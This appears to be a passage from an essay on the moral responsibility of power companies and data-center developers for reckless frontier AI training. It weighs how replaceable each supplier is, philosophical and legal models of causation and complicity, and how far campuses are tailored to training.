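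The best-known example of a laboratory getting around a slow utility is Colossus 1, a data center that xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in Memphis in 2024. At first it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for an upgrade, and ran partly off-grid for months, according to Works in Progress. Many of the generators were rented mobile units, which cost far more to run per kilowatt-hour than a large power plant.

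Ostrovsky reports that xAI used turbines to bring Colossus 1, a 140-megawatt data center, online in 122 days. xAI then trained Grok 4 there and released the model in July 2025. xAI therefore did not need the local utility to open the data center when it did, although the utility would normally have been the only company able to supply power there.

The turbines let the company start quickly, but they reportedly lacked pollution controls, and a study by University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, jumped in nearby neighborhoods. The company still planned to switch to the grid once the upgrade was complete and keep the turbines for emergencies, since grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable. The turbines replaced the utility for long enough to get the campus running.

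Powering a larger campus with on-site turbines would be harder today. xAI's turbines together could supply only about a third of Abilene's needs, and other companies have since made similar plans. Epoch AI expects the on-site gas plants at Stargate campuses to save time but raise costs. The IEA found that many such projects are still at an early stage. An AI data center's demand can rise and fall faster than a gas plant can comfortably follow, so developers also need batteries. Air permits can also take longer to get than the machinery.

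Four months is therefore the best case, for a modest-sized campus whose owner can rent equipment immediately and faces few regulatory obstacles. A developer that needs a gigawatt and starts today should expect to wait one to four years for generators, depending on the type, and perhaps longer for large new turbines from GE Vernova.

### Moving the work to another site

A laboratory can also replace its supplier by building somewhere else. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. But in April Epoch AI expected five of the large Stargate sites to take about three years from the start of construction. Part of a campus can open much sooner, as the first building at Abilene did after sixteen months. These figures exclude the time needed to find land and arrange power before construction starts.

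A laboratory with several campuses does not have to start from scratch when it replaces a site. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, it moved the extra capacity to other locations, and Crusoe went on to develop the neighboring site with Microsoft. Neither company appears to have had much trouble finding a replacement, but the new buildings did not exist yet, so changing plans was still relatively cheap.

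Moving a training run to an operating campus would take less time than building a new one, but the laboratory would have to displace other work there. It could make room by serving fewer customers or postponing experiments. Ostrovsky says AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training of a model they release. If so, a laboratory that lost one campus might still complete its most important run by giving up other research.

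Companies may also become able to divide a training run among distant sites. This is difficult now because the chips must constantly exchange data at a very high rate, which is easier when they are close together, according to Konstantin Pilz, a researcher quoted in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, according to its *AI energy use* page, but it thought companies would probably build multi-gigawatt campuses first. If companies do divide runs this way, each site and utility will matter less.

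Moving abroad would give a laboratory more sites to choose from, but it would not be much faster. The laboratory would still have to build a data center, for which two to three years is a reasonable guess, and it might need export permission for its chips. Political risk is also greater in some places than in the United States. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

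### Which suppliers are essential, and for how long

How hard a company is to replace depends greatly on when it withdraws. At Abilene, for example, a 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings, according to Epoch AI. A larger, one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in September 2025 and looked nearly complete in January 2026. If work on it had stopped that autumn, six buildings already under construction would have had no adequate connection to the grid.

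The 350-megawatt gas plant on the site could have run two or three of those buildings. The others would have had to wait for someone to finish the substation or build a replacement, and new transformers alone might have taken one to five years. Before the land was cleared, though, OpenAI and its partners could have chosen another site and lost little but planning time.

The table gives the most plausible answer for each kind of input. The times apply when a supplier refuses outright and the laboratory is willing to pay well above the usual price.

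| Input | Who is essential | Time needed to replace it | Evidence that would settle the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity as such | Power producers and grid companies together, but no single one | No replacement exists | Whether delivered chips stand idle for lack of power, or powered buildings stand empty for lack of chips |
| One region's grid | Its utility and grid operator, for campuses already built or half built there | Two to three years at a new site; possibly months with rented generators | Whether new training campuses keep finding regions that connect them quickly |
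| Turbines and transformers | Transformer makers as a group; turbine makers less so, because engines and fuel cells can do the same work | One to five years for a new order, less if another buyer gives up its place | Actual delivery dates for buyers who pay extra |
| One utility or developer | The company behind a campus that is nearly finished or already running | From a few months to about three years | How long laboratories took to recover when a supplier withdrew late |

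Information about idle chips would be the most useful evidence on whether power is the binding constraint. Power is clearly the tighter limit if many chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, as CSIS's claim implies, but not if completed buildings still lack chips. The companies know the answer but have little reason to publish it, since idle equipment worries investors.

A single utility or developer that withdrew late from a large campus could delay a training run by a year or more, or force the laboratory to make it smaller, but it could rarely prevent the run altogether. A year's delay still matters because the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky. A campus that opens a year late may therefore supply only half the power that the newest models require.

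## Does being hard to replace make a supplier more responsible?

A developer may become hard to replace once a campus is half built. Concluding that the developer is therefore more responsible for the training run requires a moral argument, which the court cases about sugar, morphine and telephone calls don't provide.

One can isolate the effect of replaceability by supposing that a laboratory trains a model recklessly and asking how much blame reaches its suppliers.

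### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a result if the result would not have happened without the act. The test works well when there is one cause, but it goes wrong when a substitute would have caused the same result.

Under the but-for test, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives an example where this fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown hers. By the but-for test, Suzy did not cause the damage, which is absurd. The same problem arises if a utility powers a training campus while an idle gas plant next door could supply the whole load and would have done so if the utility had refused. The test implies that the utility did not cause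 the training run, although it supplied all the electricity.

The test also fails when there are more contributors than the result needs. In an example by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it. *The law of causation*, a legal blog, points out that no single person's push was necessary, so the test would make nobody responsible. The UK Supreme Court used the example in *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a dispute over insurance for losses in the Covid pandemic.

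A supplier therefore cannot escape responsibility just by showing that the training run would have happened anyway. It is still an open question whether being easy to replace reduces its responsibility, and by how much.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a detailed way of grading complicity. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame depend on four things: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for its own act, how much that act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the principal's purposes. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes this as a formula:

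CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the contributor's blame. BF, the badness factor, measures how bad the wrong is, regardless of how wicked the wrongdoer is, so great pressure from rivals on the laboratory's managers would not by itself reduce a supplier's blame. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew or should have known that it was contributing, and knew or should have known that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these conditions is entirely missing, RF is zero and so is the blame. The bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint is not to blame because the clerk does not act voluntarily.

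SP stands for shared purpose. The first half of the formula doesn't include it, so a contributor whose SP is zero, such as a power company that wants only to be paid, can still be to blame. Lepora and Goodin defend this against the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that complicity requires intending to take part in a joint action. They reply that someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

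CF, the contribution factor, is where replaceability enters. Its main ingredient is centrality. To calculate it, one lists the ways in which the wrong might come about and gives each a probability. One then adds up the probabilities of the ways in which the contribution is necessary, and divides by the total for all the ways:

centrality = pM / pN

N is the number of possible ways the wrong could happen, and pN is their combined probability. M is the number of those ways in which the contribution is necessary, and pM is their combined probability. A contribution that is necessary in every way is "definitely essential" and has a centrality of 1. One that is necessary in only some of them is "potentially essential". A back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might jam, and she remains so even if the first shot kills. Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by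 what people could reasonably expect when they acted, because morality is meant to guide choices and nobody can choose with hindsight.

Nobody can meaningfully quantify how bad a catastrophe would be, and the book's abstract presents the formula only as a "decision heuristic". Still, because the formula multiplies its factors, it suggests that a supplier that is easy to replace may bear a good deal of blame if the wrong is grave enough. If the wrong is a risk of mass death, for example, the blame could remain large even after the supplier's contribution is halved.

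### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who are computer scientists, took a different route. They define a contributor's degree of responsibility for a result as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on that contribution alone. If someone wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. An act that did not cause the result at all has a degree of 0. Thus k counts changes and not contributors, and several people can each have a degree of 1 for the same result.

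Applying this to ready substitutes takes an extra assumption. Under the basic definition, one can imagine that Suzy does not throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Her throw is then decisive without any other change, so her degree of responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern say that this combination may be unreasonable because Billy never misses. If one rules it out, Billy's throw has to be removed before Suzy's becomes decisive, and her degree falls to 1/2. An idle power plant is in Billy's position. It lowers the utility's degree only if one refuses to consider a world in which the grid supply stops and nobody switches on the ready plant. Refusing seems right for a laboratory that would have billions of dollars of chips sitting idle.

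Degree of blame, as they use the term, is the contributor's average degree of responsibility across the situations the contributor thinks possible, weighted by their probability. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the suppliers of ten similar campuses knew that one campus would host a reckless run but not which, they would be equally to blame, judged by what they knew beforehand. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) later restated the definitions of both degree of responsibility and degree of blame.

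These definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgment needs both. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". Their number may therefore be one ingredient of moral responsibility, comparable to Lepora and Goodin's contribution factor. A supplier with a degree of 1 may still have done nothing wrong.

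### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory will carry out a reckless training run in one of three ways. It could use a planned campus powered by the local utility's grid (probability 0.5), use the same campus with on-site gas turbines (0.35), or move to a site in a different utility's territory (0.15). These probabilities are invented.

The local utility is necessary only in the first way, so its centrality is 0.5. Once the turbines sell out, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.65, and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the utility's centrality to 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, with unreasonable combinations ruled out, the utility's degree of responsibility before the turbines sell out is 1/3, because it has two ready substitutes.

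| Situation | Utility's centrality | Utility's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas and another site both available | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Turbines sold out, another site available | about 0.77 | 1/2 |
| No substitute | 1 | 1 |

Both measures rise as substitutes disappear, even though the utility is doing nothing differently. The campus developer's centrality starts at 0.85 because the developer is necessary in the first two ways. It falls to about 0.77 when the turbines sell out, which removes one of those ways. A chipmaker whose products the laboratory needs at any site has a centrality of 1 throughout.

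The utility may not know which row describes its situation. If it considers the first and last rows equally likely and rules out the middle one, its degree of blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is the average of 1/3 and 1, which is 2/3.

Centrality measures how likely the run is to use the utility's power. The effect of a refusal depends on what the laboratory would do next, so a centrality of 0.5 does not mean that the utility could halve the chance of the run by refusing. If the laboratory would immediately order turbines, a refusal would not prevent the run. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a different defect, because it counts a substitute that takes three years the same as one that takes a week. Describing the result more precisely can correct this. If the result is a training run in a particular year, a gas plant that cannot open until later is not a substitute, and the utility's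 degree of responsibility for a run in that year may be 1 even if its degree for a run at some time is 1/3.

### Contributions that are too small or too remote

Philosophers of war have a similar problem. Many now think that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause lose their right not to be attacked because they contribute to an unjust threat. But civilians also contribute when they make ammunition, write propaganda or vote for the war, which seems to imply that armies may target them too. To avoid this conclusion, several philosophers have argued that civilians' contributions are usually too small or too remote to make them liable to attack. Power companies could make a similar argument about the electricity they sell to an AI laboratory.

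Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, objected that this argument needs a way to measure contributions and that its defenders had not provided one, so they proposed their own. For example, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Each cause's share depends on how close it came to being enough without the other. The drunkenness's share is the probability of a crash given the drunkenness, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of a crash given the rainstorm. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the drunkenness contributed about 82 percent and the rain about 18 percent.

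The results don't match the usual lists of large and small contributions. Cécile Fabre, one of the philosophers Beebee and Kaiserman discuss, counted tightening screws on a tank engine as a small contribution and suggested that driving a truckload of munitions to an armored division might be a large one. Beebee and Kaiserman agree about the screws if anyone could tighten them and inspectors check them many times. But if only one specialist could do the job, the tank could not fight without it, and he noticed the loose screw by chance, his contribution may be very large. The driver's contribution is probably small if plenty of other drivers are waiting to take the truck. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that the type of work someone does doesn't settle how much he contributes, because much depends on the other causes and on possible replacements.

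They are equally skeptical about remoteness. In one of their examples, a man lights a bomb's slow-burning fuse, and the bomb goes off days later and kills someone. In another, the fuse goes out at once, but seconds later lightning sets off the bomb and kills someone. His act contributed more to the death in the first example, although more time passed, because lighting a fuse that will keep burning makes the death very likely.

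Knowing that a company sells electricity or builds AI data centers is not enough to tell how much it contributes. The same utility may contribute little to a campus that could easily use gas instead and a lot to one that could not. A builder's contribution is also not remote merely because years pass between the start of construction and a model's release.

The decisions made in those years do matter if they affect how likely the harm is. Lepora and Goodin hold a contributor less responsible when many chances and choices still lie ahead, because the contribution is then less certain to lead to the wrong. Powering a campus may make a reckless training run very likely. A catastrophe would still be much less likely than the run, since the model would also have to be dangerous, the safeguards would have to fail, and in some cases a malicious user would have to exploit the failure. A supplier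 may therefore play a large part in exposing the public to a risk but a much smaller part in the catastrophe, if one happens.

Victor Tadros denies that a person's degree of contribution affects whether they are liable to attack, and Beebee and Kaiserman do not claim that it does. Carolina Sartorio argues that causation does not come in degrees at all. Their debate is also about whom an army may kill. A contribution too small to justify killing a factory worker could still be large enough to justify criticizing a company, so a threshold taken from the ethics of war would be too lenient on suppliers.

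### "Someone else would supply it"

A supplier with many competitors may say that if it refused a contract, one of them would take it. People's ordinary judgments give this argument some support. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people to imagine villages where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor are all needed to build a ship. In three experiments, people generally held a contributor more responsible for the finished ship when a replacement would have been harder to find, either because there were fewer candidates or because each was less likely to be free.

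The model calculates how likely the ship would have been to fail if the village had needed to replace someone. In the first experiment, it fitted participants' answers best when each candidate had a 0.4 chance of being available. The chance that none of three other carpenters could help is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, while the chance that the one other tailor could not help is 0.6, so the model gives the tailor more of the credit.

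In these experiments, people gave much the same answers about gears in a machine as about craftspeople, which suggests they were judging causal importance more than moral responsibility. The experiments also tested only credit for good results, though Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern. They cite an earlier experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more participants were willing to let a mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided individually. A trader could think that someone else would make the deal if he didn't. The result may show that replaceable people are less responsible, but it may also show that they welcome an excuse.

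The excuse of being replaceable fails as a complete defense for the same reason the but-for test fails. If it cleared one of the twenty people pushing the bus, it would clear them all. Lepora and Goodin's approach explains why being replaceable can be a partial defense, since a replaceable contributor is still necessary in some of the ways the wrong might happen.

In practice, replacing a supplier also takes time. Lepora and Goodin discuss bomber crews, any one of which might say that the raid would have gone ahead without it. They reply that in an ordinary raid, each crew's bombs usually kill some people whom no other crew would have killed. Similarly, a supplier's refusal can make a difference by delaying a laboratory for months, even if the laboratory eventually finds the power elsewhere. A supplier that agrees prevents that delay and deprives the public of whatever benefit it would have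 brought.

The value of a delay is hard to judge. A year could give the laboratory time to improve its safeguards, or a government time to require better ones. It would do little good if the laboratory did nothing with the time, or if a competitor trained an equally dangerous model meanwhile. A power company that delayed the more careful of two laboratories might even increase the risk. So if refusing causes a delay, it does make a difference, but not necessarily for the better.

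Sometimes a supplier's refusal would cause no significant delay, as with the idle gas plant next door. Replaceability is then a good reason to think that refusing would be useless, but a weaker reason to think the supplier blameless. Someone who refuses to help nineteen others push the bus saves nobody, but few people would tell her that she might as well help them.

### Scarcity as bad luck

Companies that are hard to replace have the opposite complaint. Suppose two utilities sell the same electricity on the same terms to equally reckless laboratories. Spare turbines are available in the first utility's region but sold out in the second's, which makes the second utility harder to replace. It can seem unfair to blame the second utility more because of a shortage it did not cause.

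Almost any view that connects responsibility with results must allow some role for luck. Beebee and Kaiserman give an example in which two people deliberately start forest fires, and one of the fires happens to go out before it does much harm. Both people are equally blameworthy, they say, but only the one whose fire spread may be liable to bear harm to save its victims. Similarly, two suppliers that knowingly took the same risk might deserve the same criticism but owe the victims different amounts, because only one of the risks ended in disaster.

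Scarcity is a different sort of luck, though, because a supplier can know about it in advance. Suppose a swimmer gets into trouble off a beach where only one other person can swim. That person has a duty to go in that would be absent, or less clear, if ten lifeguards were standing beside her. She did not choose to be the only one, but that bad luck does not excuse her from helping, because the swimmer's rescue depends on her. Similarly, a utility that knows a reckless training run depends on it has a more consequential choice than one that knows it can be replaced. If it ignores that, people can criticize how it responded to the shortage, because its response was not a matter of luck.

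Her duty depends on what she knows or ought to know, and so does the utility's. A company that reasonably believed the laboratory had other offers should not bear extra blame if every other supplier turns out to have been full. Lepora and Goodin's rule of judging contributions before the event gives the same result. A developer may also have created the scarcity deliberately, by buying up sites and reserving turbines so that laboratories would need it.

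The comparison with the swimmer is limited because her duty is to help, while a supplier's would be to avoid helping someone do wrong. If ten people can swim, nine may stay on the beach once the tenth has gone in, because the drowning man needs only one rescuer. But if nine companies turn down a reckless laboratory, the tenth still has a duty to do the same. The swimmer's case therefore supports the claim that scarcity can strengthen a supplier's duty, but not the claim that plentiful supply removes it.

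### When many inputs are essential

A frontier training run needs chips, power, cooling, buildings, network cables and skilled engineers. If several suppliers are essential, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1. Likewise, if it takes both Suzy's rock and Billy's to break the bottle, each of them has a degree of 1. The critic can say that the measure is no longer useful for distinguishing between suppliers, since it makes the water company as responsible as the chipmaker.

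Beebee and Kaiserman's shares avoid this because they always add up to 1. But if blame followed the shares, each further essential supplier could reduce everyone else's blame, and a laboratory could make its suppliers look less blameworthy by splitting the work among more of them. That seems worse than the original problem. American tort law often does not reduce responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern note the standard principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, a victim may recover the whole loss from whichever wrongdoer can pay. Several people can be held fully responsible for one result without contradiction.

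Suppliers of necessary inputs can also differ in responsibility because some are easier to replace than others. The run needs both water and power, but the laboratory may have several ways to cool the chips and only one way to power them before the end of the year. In Wu and Gerstenberg's villages, a ship needed a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to float, but people still judged their responsibility differently. There are therefore fewer essential suppliers than essential inputs, though there may be more than one.

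When several suppliers are hard to replace, the other parts of Lepora and Goodin's formula determine how their responsibility differs. A water company that serves the whole city may know nothing about the training, while the developer has spent two years planning the campus with the laboratory. The two may be equally central, but the developer's responsibility factor is much higher. For a regulated utility, centrality and the responsibility factor can move in opposite directions. Being the only supplier in its territory tends to make it more central, but is also the traditional reason for giving it a duty to serve, which lowers its responsibility factor by making its contribution less voluntary.

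The objection therefore shows that being essential is not enough to make a supplier responsible. The participant argument does not depend on that idea, because its sixth premise also requires a tailored input, knowledge and the ability to do otherwise. If a supplier meets those conditions and the laboratory is doing wrong, being hard to replace increases the supplier's blame. A supplier that could not have known of the wrong, or had no real choice, bears no blame even if its centrality is 1.

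## Are the power and the buildings made for frontier training?

The argument that suppliers are participants also depends on its third premise, that they tailor the power supply and the buildings to frontier training. A campus can be custom-built without being tailored to frontier training. Its builder may have designed it for AI in general, including the everyday use of finished models, or may have signed a long contract with a company that could use it for almost anything.

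In the *Cox* ruling, a service counted as tailored to a wrong only if it had no substantial lawful use, and no training campus would meet that test. Economists use a more graded measure, asset specificity, which is the share of an asset's value that its owner would lose by putting it to the next best use. A bus loses almost no value when it changes routes, while a railway spur to a single mine loses nearly all of its value when the mine closes.

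Resale aside, custom work also matters because making something to order usually means learning about the customer's plans. A locksmith who sells padlocks knows nothing about the doors they will close. If a stranger brings him a wax impression of a lock and he cuts a key to fit it, he uses the same steel as always, but he can no longer say that he treats all customers alike, and he should have wondered whose door it was.

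Suppliers can tailor a campus through its physical design, the power plants and lines they dedicate to it, and contracts that commit them to one user for many years.

### Racks, pipes and networks

AI chips exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together, and a single rack of them can draw ten times as much power as a rack of ordinary servers. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so builders pump coolant through plates attached to the chips. The building also needs heavier cables and stronger floors. A bank could keep its computers there but would be paying for cooling and wiring it did not need. These features show that the builder planned for AI, but not necessarily for training, because companies use the same racks to run finished models for customers.

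The network is a better sign of whether buildings are made for frontier training. During training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before any can take the next step, so one slow connection delays them all. Answering a user's question takes only a small group of chips, and groups working on different questions don't need to exchange data. A fast network joining several buildings is therefore of little use except for very large training runs and a few scientific simulations.

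WTOP reported that Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is to be a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings. Abilene would be as clear an example if one network joins all eight of its buildings, letting OpenAI use them as a single machine. OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra there suggests that many of the chips can work together, but Oracle has not disclosed how many did.

Training also causes some of the swings in demand that make batteries necessary. When thousands of chips pause at once to exchange results, the campus's demand for power drops, then jumps back a moment later. A power company that helps design a system to smooth these swings is adapting its service specifically to training.

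Most of the companies on a site have little to do with these features. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and has more to do with the network that connects them than Crusoe, the builder, does. Crusoe put the buildings close together and left room for the cables. Lancium supplied land and substations on a site originally planned as a cryptocurrency mine, so its work would have suited a very different customer. If frontier training stopped, the network would lose most of its value, the buildings would lose much less, and the substations would perhaps lose the least.

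### A campus that changed hands

OpenAI's abandoned expansion at Abilene suggests that a campus intended for one laboratory can also suit other companies. Microsoft took over the project after Nvidia and Meta had reportedly shown interest, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). The project has two buildings of 336 megawatts of IT power each, which Epoch AI expects to open in September and November 2027. It will cost an estimated $25.5 billion, including chips.

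The change of hands is good evidence that the site suited companies other than OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of finished buildings, because crews were still clearing the land in January 2026. It also doesn't show whether the campus is for frontier training, since Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia all develop AI models and any of them might have trained models there.

Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rapidly expanded its existing data centers and now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Both compete with SpaceX's own AI business, so a campus that one laboratory built for itself can apparently serve another without much rebuilding.

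A data-center developer could probably fill a large AI campus even if nobody ever trained a frontier model in it, because companies other than frontier laboratories could rent the space and demand for running models is strong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

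### How much of the computing is training

Nobody publishes how much of a single campus's work is training. The best figures are for spending by whole companies. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing to develop its models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers, according to figures that Epoch AI derived from press reports. Development took about 60 percent of the total. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI cites reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Training was 52 percent of that total, and training and research together were 69 percent.

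Sixty percent is a fair estimate for development as a whole, though the share may have changed as more people use the models. The final run that produces a released model takes only a small part of development computing, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. If a final run took a tenth of it, for example, that run would account for about 6 percent of all computing at a company like Anthropic. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because engineers are fixing failed jobs or preparing the next one. Development's share of the electricity may therefore be somewhat lower than its share of the spending.

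The right figure depends on where the danger comes from. If only the final training run is reckless, a few percent of what a supplier powers counts. If the danger comes from a laboratory's whole effort to make models more capable, the experiments count too, and that effort accounts for most of what the supplier powers. But some of the harms people fear would happen during inference. A model that helps someone design a biological weapon does so by answering questions after its training is over. Suppliers who point out that their campus mostly serves customers have shown that it has many harmless uses, but not that the dangerous use is limited to a small part of it.

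A yearly average can also mislead because a laboratory may size a campus for its largest training run and fill it with other work the rest of the time. Similarly, an opera house is empty or in rehearsal for most of its hours, but its architect chose the number of seats for the performances. The suppliers could answer that demand from the laboratory's customers alone would justify the same size, which is plausible at present.

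The division between the two uses is not fixed either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may be unable to move computing to research when a cloud partner controls it, which implies that they can move the capacity they control themselves. A campus used mostly to answer questions in March could be used to train a new model in May. Its power company might notice a change in how the load varies, but the lines and transformers would be the same.

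### Power plants and contracts for one customer

The largest project to build power for a single campus is near Portsmouth, in southern Ohio, where OpenAI has leased the campus. The site is federal land where the government once enriched uranium. The Department of Energy has agreed to let the utility American Electric Power (AEP) and a consortium led by SoftBank build 10 gigawatts of generation there, mostly from gas, for a 10-gigawatt data center, according to Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE for 10 GW Data Center*. AEP will also build 765-kilovolt transmission lines, for which SB Energy has committed $4.2 billion. The president of AEP's Ohio utility called the lines "essential to powering this project".

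The project's size and location in rural Ohio are specific to one campus, and nobody would build so much there for local residents. If demand for AI collapsed, however, other customers could use the power. SB Energy has promised to make spare generation and transmission capacity available to the grid. PJM, whose grid covers Ohio, is short of capacity, so the region could use much of the plant's output if the new lines can carry that much away from the site.

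A plant without large lines to the grid is more dependent on its customer. The fuel cells at Project Jupiter in New Mexico could not supply anyone else until someone built a connection able to carry their output. Even so, an owner could sell the individual units or install them elsewhere.

A contract with an existing nuclear plant ties the buyer to the plant commercially but doesn't change the physical system. In January 2026, Meta agreed to buy more than 2.1 gigawatts from two Ohio nuclear plants that the generator Vistra already runs. Vistra said the electricity would still flow through the mid-Atlantic grid for all customers, according to WTOP, so nobody can trace it to Meta's chips. Vistra also said the agreement gave it the certainty to apply for 20-year license renewals, so the deal may still affect how long the reactors run.

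New reactors depend more on their buyers. Meta's agreement with the reactor company TerraPower provides funding for two units that could supply up to 690 megawatts from as early as 2032, and gives Meta rights to energy from up to six more. Its deal with Oklo, another reactor company, supports a 1.2-gigawatt power campus in Pike County, where the Portsmouth site is. Together with Vistra's plants, these deals cover up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, more than six times the size of Prometheus. Amazon, AEP and X-energy are exploring a 960-megawatt nuclear project at a former coal plant in Indiana (Walton, 2026, *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*). If they go ahead, Amazon would buy the power under a long contract that covers the cost of the plant and its operation.

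The plant might not be built without Amazon's promise, but that would not make the plant essential to any training run that anyone has planned. Power that arrives in the 2030s will serve models that nobody has designed yet, if it serves training at all. A reactor on a public grid can also supply households for the rest of its life if the first buyer leaves.

A long lease of a whole campus ties the developer more closely to the tenant's work. SB Energy will know whose work it is housing throughout OpenAI's twenty-year lease of the Ohio site. OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power falls in between, because it names one customer but the power comes from a shared grid.

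The third premise is therefore largely true of AI in general. For frontier training, it is true of some networks and the equipment that steadies the load, but only partly true of the rest. A supplier can truthfully say that nearly everything it provides would suit a company that only ran finished models. How much that helps the supplier depends on why tailoring should matter. Philosophers of war have argued about a similar distinction for decades.

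### What soldiers need to fight and what they need to live

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that an army may attack workers in an enemy tank factory, at least while they are in the factory, but not the farmers who feed the enemy's troops. He reasons that although both groups of civilians help the enemy's army, the workers make what soldiers need to fight, while the farmers supply what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live.

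The reason is that, in Walzer's view, people lose their right not to be attacked when they pose a danger to others. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* quotes the passage where he says this. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, explains that Walzer considers civilians in general "materially innocent", meaning harmless.

A soldier would still need food if he left the army, because he is human, but he would no longer need a tank. OpenAI's offices need light and heating, as any company's do, so the utility that supplies them is like the farmer who feeds the soldier. But OpenAI would have no use for a gigawatt substation if it gave up AI, so a dedicated substation is like the tank, even though the electricity passing through it is no different from the electricity that lights the offices.

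But OpenAI would still need the substation if it stopped training and only ran its existing models. This makes the substation more like an army truck than a tank, since an army needs trucks both to fight a war and to bring food to earthquake victims. Walzer's line identifies what an army needs as an army, but not which of its missions are wrong. Applied to a campus, it separates what a laboratory needs as an AI company from what it needs as an ordinary business, but it does not separate dangerous training from everything else the laboratory does.

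Cécile Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, challenged the distinction between supplying weapons and supplying food. She pointed out that workers give an army its weapons and transport, but also food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care. Soldiers would need to eat as civilians too, but feeding them during a war helps them to kill, because they cannot fight if they are starving. If their war is unjust, the baker contributes to an injustice as the tank builder does, and the fact that everyone needs food is not a sufficient defense.

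According to Bazargan, Fabre holds that civilians who contribute to a war are still immune from attack, but for reasons that depend on circumstances. Most wars have both just and unjust aims, and civilians usually cannot know which their work promotes. Jeff McMahan, a prominent critic of Walzer, similarly argues that paying taxes does not usually make a citizen a legitimate target, because taxes fund so many worthy things.

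If Fabre is right, a utility cannot defend itself just by saying that electricity is a necessity of life, even if it built nothing special for the laboratory. Her reasons for sparing civilians also give suppliers a different defense. A campus has harmless uses alongside any dangerous one, and its power company often cannot tell which use the electricity is serving at a given hour. But this defense fits a taxpayer better than a developer, because the taxpayer pays into a common fund and has no say in how the army spends it, while a developer has one tenant and can ask what it is doing.

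Fabre has the stronger argument about what counts as a contribution. Still, many people feel that the tank builder is closer to the war than the baker is, and the locksmith example suggests why. Unlike bakers, tank builders have to think about killing to do their job well. On this view, tailoring is mainly evidence of what suppliers had to learn and think about, and adds little blame itself.

A dedicated substation is fairly weak evidence of this sort. Its engineers must know how much power the campus will draw, from what date, and how suddenly the load will change, but they can do excellent work without learning anything about the model. The people who design a network for one enormous run are in a different position, because they design it to meet that run's requirements.

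### Power for the bomb

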